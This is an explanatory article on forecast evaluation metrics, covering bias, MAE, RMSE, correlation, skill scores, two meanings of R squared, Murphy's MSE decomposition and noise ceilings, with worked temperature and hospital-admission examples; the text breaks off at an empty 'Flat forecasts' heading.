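# Choosing forecast skill metrics when correlation and error disagree, and how accuracy falls with forecast horizon

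## Forecasts, baselines and the scores that compare them

A forecast is a statement about a quantity that will be observed later, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, next month's sales, or the number of influenza hospital admissions in the week after next. Forecast verification, which economists and data scientists usually call forecast evaluation, measures how well forecasts agree with outcomes. Much of its vocabulary comes from meteorology, but its methods apply to any field where forecasts can be paired with observations.

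Agreement between forecasts and observations can be measured in more than one way, and the measures can conflict. Temperature forecasts may rise and fall with the observed temperature and still be ten degrees too warm every day. Other forecasts may have small errors but barely correlate with the observed changes. Which forecasts count as good depends on the score, and often on what the user needs them for.

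### Origin, horizon and type of forecast

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes the forecast. The forecast horizon, or lead time, is the time between the last data the forecaster could use and the moment the forecast is about. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), a weekly forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the origin is 7 January, the data end on 3 January and the forecasts run to 24 January. The furthest forecast has a horizon of three weeks, counted from 3 January, although it is for a date only 17 days after the origin.

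Conventions for numbering forecast horizons differ, which can spoil a comparison. The FluSight Forecast Hub, which collects influenza forecasts from US modelling teams, gives the week before the submission deadline a horizon of −1 and the current week a horizon of 0. If the current week ends on 10 January, the week ending 24 January is horizon 2. A European influenza hub would number that same week horizon 3, because it counts from the last week with data, according to its page *Targets and Horizons*. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) puts the origin at the last known data point, which makes no difference as long as data arrive without delay. It also describes rolling-origin evaluation, the usual way of collecting enough forecasts to judge a method, in which the forecaster moves the origin forward through the series, makes a new forecast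 each time, and scores them all.

A point forecast is a single number, such as 15 °C, and is usually the mean or median of what the forecaster thinks possible. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 70% chance of rain or a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Probabilistic forecasts need their own scores, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the weighted interval score (WIS). The scores below are for point forecasts.

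### Five scores on ten days of temperatures

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), maintains a public guide to verification. The guide's running example is a set of ten maximum-temperature forecasts from *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of a 1989 manual by Stanski and colleagues. All values are in degrees Celsius.

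| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observation | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error | 6 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Squared error | 36 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

Here $f_i$ is a forecast, $o_i$ is the matching observation and $n$ is the number of pairs. The error is $f_i - o_i$, which is positive when the forecast is too high. Many statisticians use $o_i - f_i$ instead, so readers need to know the sign convention to interpret a table of biases.

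**Bias** is the average error, and it equals the mean forecast minus the mean observation:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i) = \bar f - \bar o$$

Bias shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, in the units of the data. Here the ten errors sum to 8 °C, so the bias is 0.8 °C, which is slightly too warm. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a small bias is not evidence of small errors. *Common Verification Methods* gives a second set of forecasts for the same ten days that also has a bias of 0.8 °C, but those forecasts miss by 6.4 °C on average. Even swapping a year's winter and summer forecasts would leave the annual bias unchanged.

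**Mean absolute error (MAE)** drops the signs before averaging:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i - o_i|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, also in the units of the data. The absolute errors sum to 28 °C, so the MAE is 2.8 °C.

**Mean squared error (MSE)** and its root, **RMSE**, weigh large misses more heavily:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

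The squared errors sum to 100, so the MSE is 10 °C². Taking the square root gives an RMSE of 3.2 °C, which is in the same unit as the forecasts. Day 1 accounts for 36% of the squared error but only 21% of the absolute error. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. A wide gap between them is therefore a sign that a few large errors dominate.

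Those few misses can decide which forecast scores better. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of a product whose monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12. One forecast is a flat 11, and the other follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The zigzag forecast is biased, yet it has the lower MAE (0.5 against 1) and the lower MSE (0.25 against 1). If demand in one of the ten months is 20 instead of 10, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the flat forecast now has the lower MSE (9 against 11.25).

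**Pearson correlation ($r$)** measures how closely the pairs of forecasts and observations follow a straight line, any rising straight line when $r$ is positive:

$$r = \frac{\sum (f_i - \bar f)(o_i - \bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_i - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (o_i - \bar o)^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and has no units. For the ten days, the numerator is 358 and the two sums of squares are 302 and 507.6, giving $r = 0.914$. Subtracting the means removes any constant bias, and the division removes any difference of scale, so neither affects $r$.

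Correlation is also sensitive to unusual days, and removing a bad forecast can lower it. Day 1 was the coldest day and had the worst forecast, which was six degrees too warm. Leaving it out improves the RMSE from 3.2 to 2.7 °C but lowers $r$ from 0.914 to 0.864, because the forecast correctly put that day at the cold end of the range, which raises the correlation despite the large error.

Suppose a software fault adds 10 degrees to every forecast. The table compares the result with the original forecasts and the manual's second set.

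| Score | Original forecasts | Every forecast 10 °C higher | Manual's second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (°C) | 0.8 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| MAE (°C) | 2.8 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| RMSE (°C) | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| $r$ | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.506 |

The faulty forecasts match the originals on correlation and score much better than the second set, but they have the largest MAE and RMSE of the three. The measures disagree because the fault is a constant error, which increases MAE and RMSE without affecting correlation. Anyone who notices the error can subtract it, but this correction doesn't help a person who dresses for the forecast as issued.

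### Baselines and skill

An MAE of 2.8 °C means little on its own. *Error measures* gives a sales example in which an average error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. Knowing the scale isn't enough, because some series are easier to forecast than others. Forecasters usually compare the forecast with a baseline, a reference forecast that takes no expertise to produce.

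Two common baselines are persistence and climatology. Persistence repeats the latest observed value; data scientists call it the naïve forecast. It serves as a standard of comparison, especially at very short range, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *persistence forecast*. Climatology gives the long-run average, usually for the time of year, and ignores current conditions.

A skill score turns the comparison into a single number:

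$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{forecast}} - \text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{score}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{score}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as good as the baseline has a skill of 0. Negative skill means the forecast did worse than the baseline. The formula works whether high or low scores are good, since the numerator and denominator change sign together. For MAE and MSE, a perfect score is zero, so the formula simplifies to one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. This is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes.

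The Joint Working Group uses 14 °C as the climatological temperature for the ten days. Forecasting 14 °C every day gives an MSE of 50.8. The actual forecasts have an MSE of 10, so their skill over climatology is $1 - 10/50.8 = 0.80$. Persistence repeats the previous day's temperature, so the comparison with it starts on day 2 and assumes the forecasts were made one day ahead. On days 2 to 10, persistence has an MSE of 27.7 and the forecasts have an MSE of 7.1, which gives a skill of 0.74. Skill over climatology on the same nine days is 0.77, so persistence is slightly harder to beat.

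In this example, the choice of underlying score matters more than the choice of baseline. The same forecasts for those nine days have a skill over persistence of 0.74 when it is computed from MSE, but 0.46 when it is computed from MAE. A claim that a model has "74% skill" is therefore incomplete without the score, the baseline and the period. Skill scores are also unstable for samples as small as nine days.

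Negative skill also occurs in published research. Hewamalage and colleagues reran Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on a widely used set of daily exchange rates. Over a horizon of 96 days, its MSE was 0.149, compared with 0.078 for repeating the last known rate, which gives a skill of about −0.9. The paper that introduced Autoformer did not include this baseline, and without it the network looked competitive.

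Anomaly correlation, a variant common in weather forecasting, subtracts climatology from forecasts and observations before correlating them, so that predicting a warmer July than January does not raise the score. The centred version also subtracts the average anomaly, so a constant bias has no effect on it. The uncentred version skips that step. On the ten days, with climatology at 14 °C, adding 10 degrees to every forecast cuts the uncentred value from 0.904 to 0.43. The Joint Working Group describes anomaly correlation as insensitive to bias, which is true only of the centred version.

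### Two quantities called R squared

Many evaluations report an "R squared", and the name covers two different things. One is the square of the correlation, $r^2$. The other is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (o_i - f_i)^2}{\sum (o_i - \bar o)^2} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance of the observations}}$$

This second quantity is a skill score based on MSE, with the mean of the observations as its baseline. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) defines it in just that spirit, as a comparison between a prediction model and one that ignores all the predictors. (There are further variants. Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*, cite a review that found eight definitions and recommended this one.)

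For the ten temperature forecasts, $r^2$ is 0.836 and one minus the ratio of MSE to variance is 0.803. Adding 10 degrees to every forecast leaves $r^2$ unchanged but lowers the second score to −1.48. A negative score means that the average observation would have been a better forecast. Newcomers sometimes mistake it for a bug because the score is also called R squared, but it is not the square of anything and can be negative.

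Squared correlation and one minus the ratio of mean squared error (MSE) to the variance of the observations are easy to confuse because they are equal when an analyst fits a linear regression by least squares and scores it on the same data. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) traces this to the fitting procedure, which forces the errors to be uncorrelated with the fitted values. The errors also average zero when the regression includes a constant. The variance of the observations then equals the variance of the fitted values plus the MSE, and both formulas give the fitted values' share of the total. The two can differ for forecasts of the future, because nobody can fit a model to outcomes that haven't happened.

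Alexander and colleagues warn against making the two scores match again by drawing a new best-fit line through the test data and reporting that line's score. For the ten days, the line is roughly observation = 1.19 × forecast − 3.6, and it scores 0.836. But fitting it requires all ten observations, so that score describes a correction made with hindsight. The forecasts people actually received scored 0.803. *Common Verification Methods* wrongly gives the correlation as the square root of one minus MSE over variance, which for its own ten days comes to 0.896 instead of 0.914.

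The baseline in the second formula also relies on hindsight, because the mean of the observations isn't known until the period is over. The manual therefore prefers the long-term climatological mean, which is always available to forecasters. The two means barely differ in this example (14.2 against 14 °C) but can differ greatly in an unusual season.

Both quantities also depend on how much the observations vary. Alexander and colleagues show a data set with an $R^2$ of 0.49, then extend its range while keeping the errors identical. $R^2$ rises to 0.79, while the RMSE stays the same. They recommend reporting RMSE in any case, since a chemist who wants a melting point cares whether the typical error is 0.1 °C or 100 °C.

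### Accuracy, association, skill and value

The American meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced much of the language the field uses to distinguish these ideas. In *What is a good forecast*, Murphy (1993) described three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people gain by using forecasts to make decisions.

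All the measures computed so far describe forecast quality, which Murphy divided into several attributes. Accuracy, measured by MAE and RMSE, is how close individual forecasts are to the corresponding observations. Association, measured by $r$, is the strength of the linear relationship between them. Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline, and bias is a separate attribute. So the forecasts with 10 degrees added kept their association but lost their accuracy, and therefore their skill.

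Practitioners use "accuracy" and "skill" more loosely. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* cautions that people often say "accurate" when they mean good in general. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) uses "forecast skill" for three measures, only one of which, relative WIS, involves a baseline.

A forecast's quality does not determine its value to the people who use it. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right, but useless. The Joint Working Group gives the opposite example of a weather model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. The forecast would do very poorly on most standard scores, but a forecaster writing a public warning for the region could find it very useful. At an airport, where unforeseen fog is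 costly, it may be sensible to deliberately forecast fog too often and accept the false alarms, even though this worsens any score based on squared errors.

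## How correlation and squared error are connected

Correlation and MSE can rank the same forecasts differently, but an exact equation connects them. It expresses MSE using only the correlation $r$, the bias, and the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, $s_f$ and $s_o$. An evaluator can use it to work out how much of a forecast's error comes from weak association and how much comes from faults that a simple correction could remove.

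### Splitting the mean squared error

The derivation starts by measuring each forecast from the average forecast, $f_i' = f_i - \bar f$, and each observation from the average observation, $o_i' = o_i - \bar o$. Every error is then the bias plus the difference between these two departures:

$$f_i - o_i = (\bar f - \bar o) + (f_i' - o_i')$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared bias, the square of the second bracket, and a cross term equal to twice the bias times the second bracket. The cross term averages to zero, because departures from a mean always cancel. So

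$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i' - o_i')^2$$

The remaining square expands to $f_i'^2 + o_i'^2 - 2f_i'o_i'$. Averaged over all the pairs, the first part is the variance of the forecasts, $s_f^2$, and the second is the variance of the observations, $s_o^2$. The average of the products $f_i'o_i'$ is the covariance. Since $r$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, the covariance equals $r s_f s_o$, and the result is

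$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2\,r\,s_f\,s_o$$

For the ten days of temperatures, the right-hand side is 0.64 + 30.2 + 50.76 − 71.6 = 10.0, which matches the MSE found earlier. The variances must be calculated by dividing by $n$. Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead, which makes the right-hand side 11.04 and the identity seem to fail.

Correlation appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by $s_f$. If the forecasts barely vary, even a perfect correlation reduces the error only slightly. If they vary a lot, $s_f^2$ adds error that a modest correlation can't offset.

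### Murphy's decomposition of skill

In 1988 Murphy turned this identity into a statement about skill. His simplest version uses the mean of the observations as the baseline, so skill is one minus MSE over $s_o^2$, and the identity gives

$$\text{skill} = 2r\frac{s_f}{s_o} - \left(\frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{s_o}\right)^2$$

Adding and subtracting $r^2$ turns the first two terms into a square:

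$$\text{skill} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{s_o}\right)^2$$

The first term, $r^2$, is the potential skill. The second is the loss from wrong amplitude, which occurs when the forecasts vary too much or too little for their correlation. Murphy called this conditional bias, because the average error then depends on whether the forecast is high or low. The third term is the loss from systematic bias. Neither loss can be negative, so skill cannot exceed $r^2$.

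The temperature forecasts have a potential skill of 0.836. Subtracting 0.020 for wrong amplitude and 0.013 for bias gives the actual skill of 0.803 calculated earlier. Adding 10 °C to every forecast changes only the bias term, which grows from 0.013 to 2.30 and lowers the skill to the −1.48 found earlier.

The same skill value can result from different faults. Perfectly correlated forecasts of the right amplitude have a skill of 0.80 if their bias is 0.45 times the standard deviation of the observations. Unbiased forecasts with perfect correlation also score 0.80 if they vary 55% as much as the observations. So do forecasts with no correctable fault and an $r$ of 0.89. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) found the same ambiguity by corrupting a series in 20 steps of increasing severity. A skill of 0.80 corresponded to step 16 for bias, step 10 for variability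 and step 3 for correlation.

That experiment used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is what hydrologists call this skill score when they compare simulated and observed river flow. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, separated it into the same components of mean bias, variability and correlation, then recombined them into a new score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* argues that composite scores are subjective and hard to interpret, even when their components are clear, and recommends reporting components of the MSE instead. The components are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a forecast.

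Weather services have adopted this practice for forecasts 30 days to two years ahead. The WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires the correlation, the ratio of the standard deviations and the bias at each grid point, alongside the skill score.

### The ceiling that correlation sets

Skill reaches $r^2$ when the bias is zero and $s_f = r s_o$. The MSE is then $s_o^2(1 - r^2)$, so the smallest RMSE that forecasts with a given positive correlation can have is

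$$\text{RMSE}_{\min} = s_o\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The table gives this minimum as a share of $s_o$, the RMSE of a constant forecast equal to the observed mean. The last column shows the RMSE of unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the observations do.

| $r$ | Highest possible skill, $r^2$ | Smallest RMSE ÷ $s_o$ | RMSE ÷ $s_o$ when $s_f = s_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.954 | 1.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
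| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.600 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.312 | 0.316 |

Even with the ideal mean and amplitude, forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 have an RMSE less than 5% below that of a constant forecast set at the evaluation window's mean. Such forecasts can still be useful, partly because nobody knows that mean in advance, but the correlation alone is not evidence of a large reduction in error. Increases in correlation lower the smallest possible RMSE much more when the correlation is already high. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers it by 9%, while raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it by 28%.

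The best amplitude is $r s_o$, not $s_o$, so the best forecasts vary less than reality. This is because imperfect forecasts contain noise, and keeping all of that noise adds error. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A forecaster can learn about the first part before the event but not the second. A forecaster who knows the first part exactly has an MSE of 1, compared with 2 for one who ignores it and always forecasts the average, zero.

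Now suppose the forecaster sees the first part with independent noise added, also with a variance of 1. Using this noisy value as the forecast gives a correlation of 0.5 and an MSE of 2, no better than always forecasting zero. Halving every forecast leaves the correlation at 0.5 but reduces the MSE to 1.5. The forecaster has no new information, but less of the noise now enters the forecast.

Forecasts that vary as much as the observations and have no bias have a skill of $2r - 1$, so they need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean. The WMO standard gives this threshold as approximately 0.5. Its baseline for each year is the average of the other years, which is slightly less accurate than the average of all years, so the threshold falls to about 0.46 with 30 years of data.

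Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, examined a small sample of real weather forecasts with lead times of one to ten days. They treated squared anomaly correlation as potential skill. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias, which they described as the penalty for keeping features in the forecast that were no longer predictable.

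The ceiling applies to squared error. No equally simple formula connects $r$ to MAE, and minimizing MAE generally requires a different forecast amplitude from minimizing MSE.

### Recalibrating with a straight line

Linear recalibration replaces each forecast $f$ with $a + bf$. The values that minimise the MSE are those of the least-squares line through the pairs, with the observation on the vertical axis:

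$$b = r\frac{s_o}{s_f}, \qquad a = \bar o - b\bar f$$

This correction removes the bias and gives the forecasts the ideal amplitude, so its skill on the data used for the fit is exactly $r^2$. If the standard deviations stay the same, a weaker correlation gives a flatter line, which keeps the corrected forecasts closer to the mean. With no correlation, the line is horizontal and every corrected forecast equals the mean. If the correlation is negative, so is the slope. In Pohle's example, a forecaster who knows the first part exactly but reverses its sign has an MSE of 5, and reversing the sign again reduces it to 1.

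Anyone using the forecasts in real time has to fit the line on earlier data, because $\bar o$, $s_o$ and $r$ for the coming period are still unknown. The table shows how much this matters for the ten temperatures. It compares the RMSE on days 6 to 10 without recalibration, after recalibration with a line fitted on days 1 to 5, and after recalibration with a line fitted in hindsight on days 6 to 10.

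| Forecasts for days 6–10 | RMSE as issued (°C) | With the line from days 1–5 | With the line from days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Every forecast 10 °C higher | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Recalibrating with hindsight appears to improve the original forecasts, but the correction available on day 5 makes them worse. These forecasts were 2.2 °C too warm on average over the first five days and 0.6 °C too cold over the next five, so the correction lowered forecasts that were already too low. For the faulty forecasts, the same procedure cuts the RMSE by more than half, because the 10 °C error is large and constant. Recalibration works best when faults persist and there is enough past data to estimate them, which takes far more than five days. Pohle adds that structural change, which alters the relation between forecasts and outcomes, can complicate the correction even with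 a longer record.

Until a correction has worked on later data, a high correlation shows only potential skill. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, propose reporting this potential explicitly. Their baseline is the best linear blend of climatology and persistence, which is harder to beat than a constant. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between each observation and the one a forecast horizon earlier, the potential skill is

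$$\text{potential RMSE skill} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - r^2}{1 - \gamma^2}}$$

Forecasts with $r = 0.9$ could have an RMSE 56% lower than that of a constant forecast, but only 27% lower than that of this blend with $\gamma = 0.8$.

Mayer and Yang tested the formula on 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each covering the same year. The set with the lowest MSE had an actual RMSE skill of 36.1%, and the set with the lowest MAE had 33.7%. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, so the two sets contained almost the same information and differed mainly in calibration. Some heavily biased forecasts also had high potential skill, and Mayer and Yang warn against reading it as actual skill. Murphy (1995) likewise concluded in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* that $r$ and $r^2$ alone are not enough to judge performance with confidence.

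### When the relation is not a straight line

A straight line can't correct every systematic mistake. Suppose a model forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when the outcomes are 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The correlation is 0.76, so the best linear correction has a skill of only 0.58. Yet each outcome is 10 raised to the power of the forecast, so anyone who noticed the pattern could convert the forecasts into the exact outcomes. Therefore $r^2$ is the upper limit on skill only for forecasts as issued and for linear corrections of them.

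A more general method replaces the line with the average outcome for each forecast value. If inflation averages 3% whenever a forecaster predicts 2%, the recalibrated forecast in those cases is 3%. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use these recalibrated forecasts to split the MSE into three components:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

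Miscalibration is the mean squared distance between the original and the recalibrated forecasts, and it includes the squared bias. Discrimination, which Pohle calls resolution, is the mean squared distance between the recalibrated forecasts and the mean of the observations. It measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. Uncertainty is the variance of the observations, which does not depend on the forecasts. Skill against the mean of the observations is the difference between discrimination and miscalibration, divided by uncertainty.

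If the average outcomes lie on a straight line, this split is the same as Murphy's 1988 decomposition, with discrimination equal to $r^2 s_o^2$ and miscalibration equal to $\text{bias}^2 + (s_f - r s_o)^2$. For the ten temperatures, using the fitted line, the MSE is 1.68 − 42.44 + 50.76 = 10.0. If the average outcomes lie on a curve, the curvature counts as miscalibration in the general split, but it lowers $r^2$ as if the forecasts held less information. In the example with powers of ten, discrimination equals uncertainty and all the error is miscalibration.

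The split can also show where an improvement came from. Gneiting and Resin compared two sets of forecasts of butterfly numbers on a logarithmic scale. A ridge regression, a linear model with deliberately small coefficients, had an MSE of 0.224, compared with 0.262 for a simple reference model. Both were well calibrated, so the regression's advantage came from better discrimination.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the average outcome for each forecast value, and the result depends on the method. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which assumes only that average outcomes do not fall as forecasts rise. It sorts the pairs by forecast and averages neighbouring observations wherever they decrease. In the temperature data, forecasts of 9 and 10 °C preceded observations of 12 and 8 °C, so both recalibrated values become 10 °C.

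For all ten days, isotonic regression leaves an MSE of 2.5, which implies a miscalibration of 7.5, compared with 1.68 for the straight line. With so few pairs, much of the difference probably arises because isotonic regression is more flexible and has fitted noise. Pohle uses kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar forecasts and allows the curve to fall as well as rise. It can therefore reveal where higher forecasts really do go with lower outcomes, but Gneiting and Resin found that it could also produce implausible dips and overstate discrimination.

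*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) returns to linear recalibration and adds inference to judge whether a difference in miscalibration or discrimination is larger than expected by chance. For short records, a straight-line fit reported with its uncertainty is usually safer. Isotonic regression is more useful when there are many forecasts and a plot of outcomes against forecasts shows a clear bend.

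## When a low correlation goes with small errors

Forecasts can have no correlation with the outcomes and still be close to them every time. This usually happens when the outcomes barely vary, because a forecast that stays near their usual level can't miss by much.

### Eight weeks of hospital admissions

Suppose a hospital forecasts its admissions one week ahead for eight weeks, with these results.

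| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 48 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Forecast | 50 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Error | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Admissions and forecasts both average 50, so the bias is zero. The correlation depends on the sum of the products of their deviations from 50. The only nonzero products are 2, −1 and −1, in weeks 2, 4 and 6, and they sum to zero, so $r = 0$. The squared errors sum to 32, which gives an MSE of 4 and an RMSE of 2.0 admissions, or 4% of the mean.

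With no bias and no correlation, the MSE is the variance of the admissions (3.5) plus the variance of the forecasts (0.5). A constant forecast of 50 has no variance, so its MSE is 3.5 and its RMSE is 1.87. The small movements in the forecasts therefore only added error. The forecasts have no skill over the mean of these eight weeks, although nobody knew in advance that the mean would be 50.

A persistence forecast could have been made at the time. Over weeks 2 to 8 its RMSE is 3.07, and the forecasts' RMSE is 2.0, which is 35% lower. But persistence is a weak baseline when a series fluctuates at random around a steady level, because it carries last week's random departure into this week's forecast. This gives it twice the MSE of a forecast at that level. The average of all earlier weeks was also available, and its RMSE is 2.40. The forecasts beat it only because of week 2, when the average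 rested on a single week. Over weeks 3 to 8, the average has an RMSE of 2.01 and the forecasts have an RMSE of 2.12.

### A narrow range of outcomes

Correlation measures errors against the spread of the observations, so the same errors give a lower $r$ when the spread is small. Suppose each forecast equals the true outcome plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s_e$. The covariance of forecasts and observations is then $s_o^2$, and

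$$r = \frac{s_o}{\sqrt{s_o^2 + s_e^2}}$$

The table keeps $s_e$ at 10 and changes only the spread of the observations.

| Standard deviation of observations | $r$ | RMSE of forecasts | RMSE of a constant at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.894 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 10 | 5 |

The forecasts have the same average error in every row, but they compare differently with a constant forecast. In the first row, a constant forecast would have ten times the error, and in the last row it would have half the error. A narrow range of observed values can explain a low correlation, but it also makes a simple baseline harder to beat.

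Medical statisticians have warned about this effect for decades. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94 across all 17 people, but 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. Bland and Altman call it absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each group than overall. In their published readings, the meters agreed more closely for the four people above 500, with a root mean square difference of 27 litres per minute compared with 38 for all 17 people, despite the lower correlation.

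Researchers have continued to make this mistake. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was weak or absent among patients with an index between 25 and 35, and the researchers concluded that measuring the waist was especially important in that group. Bland and Altman attribute the drop to the narrow range of index values. An evaluator could make the same mistake with influenza forecasts by calculating $r$ for the quiet summer weeks alone and concluding that the model stops working in summer.

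### Noise in the observations

Some of the variation in a series is random, and no forecaster can predict it. Counts of independent events, such as unrelated admissions, roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose the underlying admission rate averages 50 a week, with a standard deviation of 3 between weeks. The variance of the observed counts is then $3^2 + 50 = 59$. A forecaster who knew the exact rate every week would have a correlation of only $3/\sqrt{59} = 0.39$ and an RMSE of $\sqrt{50} = 7.1$. Always forecasting 50 would give an RMSE of 7.7, so knowing the rate exactly reduces the error by 8%.

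Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proves the general rule. The best forecast is the expected outcome given everything the forecaster knows. The remaining noise is uncorrelated with that forecast, so the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the highest correlation available:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the best forecast}}{\text{variance of the observations}}}$$

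Researchers who predict brain scans use the same ratio and call it the noise ceiling, as in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. An evaluator can estimate the numerator by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observations. For Poisson counts, the noise variance equals the mean count.

This calculation also shows that the eight-week example is unrealistically steady. Its mean is 50 but its variance is only 3.5, and Poisson counts would vary that little in about one in a thousand eight-week periods. With real admissions at this level, any forecaster's RMSE would usually be about 7 rather than 2.

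The highest achievable correlation rises with the size of the population. If the rate still varies by 6% but the mean count is 500 instead of 50, perfect knowledge of the rate gives an $r$ of 0.80. With a mean of 5,000, it gives 0.97. Forecasts based on the same understanding of an epidemic can therefore have a low correlation for a county and a high one for the whole country.

Data from US forecasting hubs fit this pattern. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, scored the forecastability of hospital-admission series from 0% (pure noise) to 100% (a perfect sine wave). For COVID-19 in the 2022–23 season, scores ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country. As the score rose from 10% to 30%, the relative error of the hub's combined forecast fell from about 25% to 21%. White and León suggest that larger populations give a better ratio of signal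 to noise. However, their score is sensitive to how often the data arrive. With weekly instead of daily data, its link to population size was statistically significant in only one of four combinations of disease and season.

Hong and Baker (2025), in *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting*, saw a similar effect when forecasting respiratory syncytial virus in 34 US states. Their model was less accurate in states such as Vermont, where incidence is low, seasons are weak and weekly numbers are volatile.

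Noise also limits how small an error can be. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, complain that forecasters routinely ask what MAE they achieved without asking how low it could have been. They rate an MAE of 70% of mean sales as excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, because Poisson noise alone produces an error about that large, but they rate 20% as disappointing for a product that sells 100 a day. The Poisson minimum is only approximate, because customers who buy several units at once raise it, as would families admitted to hospital together.

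The same check makes some errors that seem large look better. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* reports an MAE of 3.75 patients an hour, or 22% of the average of 17.1. If arrivals were Poisson, a forecaster who knew the true rate would still have an MAE of about 3.3, or 19%, so most of the reported error would be noise that no model could remove.

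A low ceiling doesn't fully explain every low correlation. Cumlin tested a model that predicts how listeners rate the quality of speech recordings. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the model's correlation with the ratings was 0.39, while disagreement among listeners limited the achievable correlation to 0.70. Noisy ratings explain part of the shortfall, but a better model could have come much closer to that ceiling.

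### Flat forecasts

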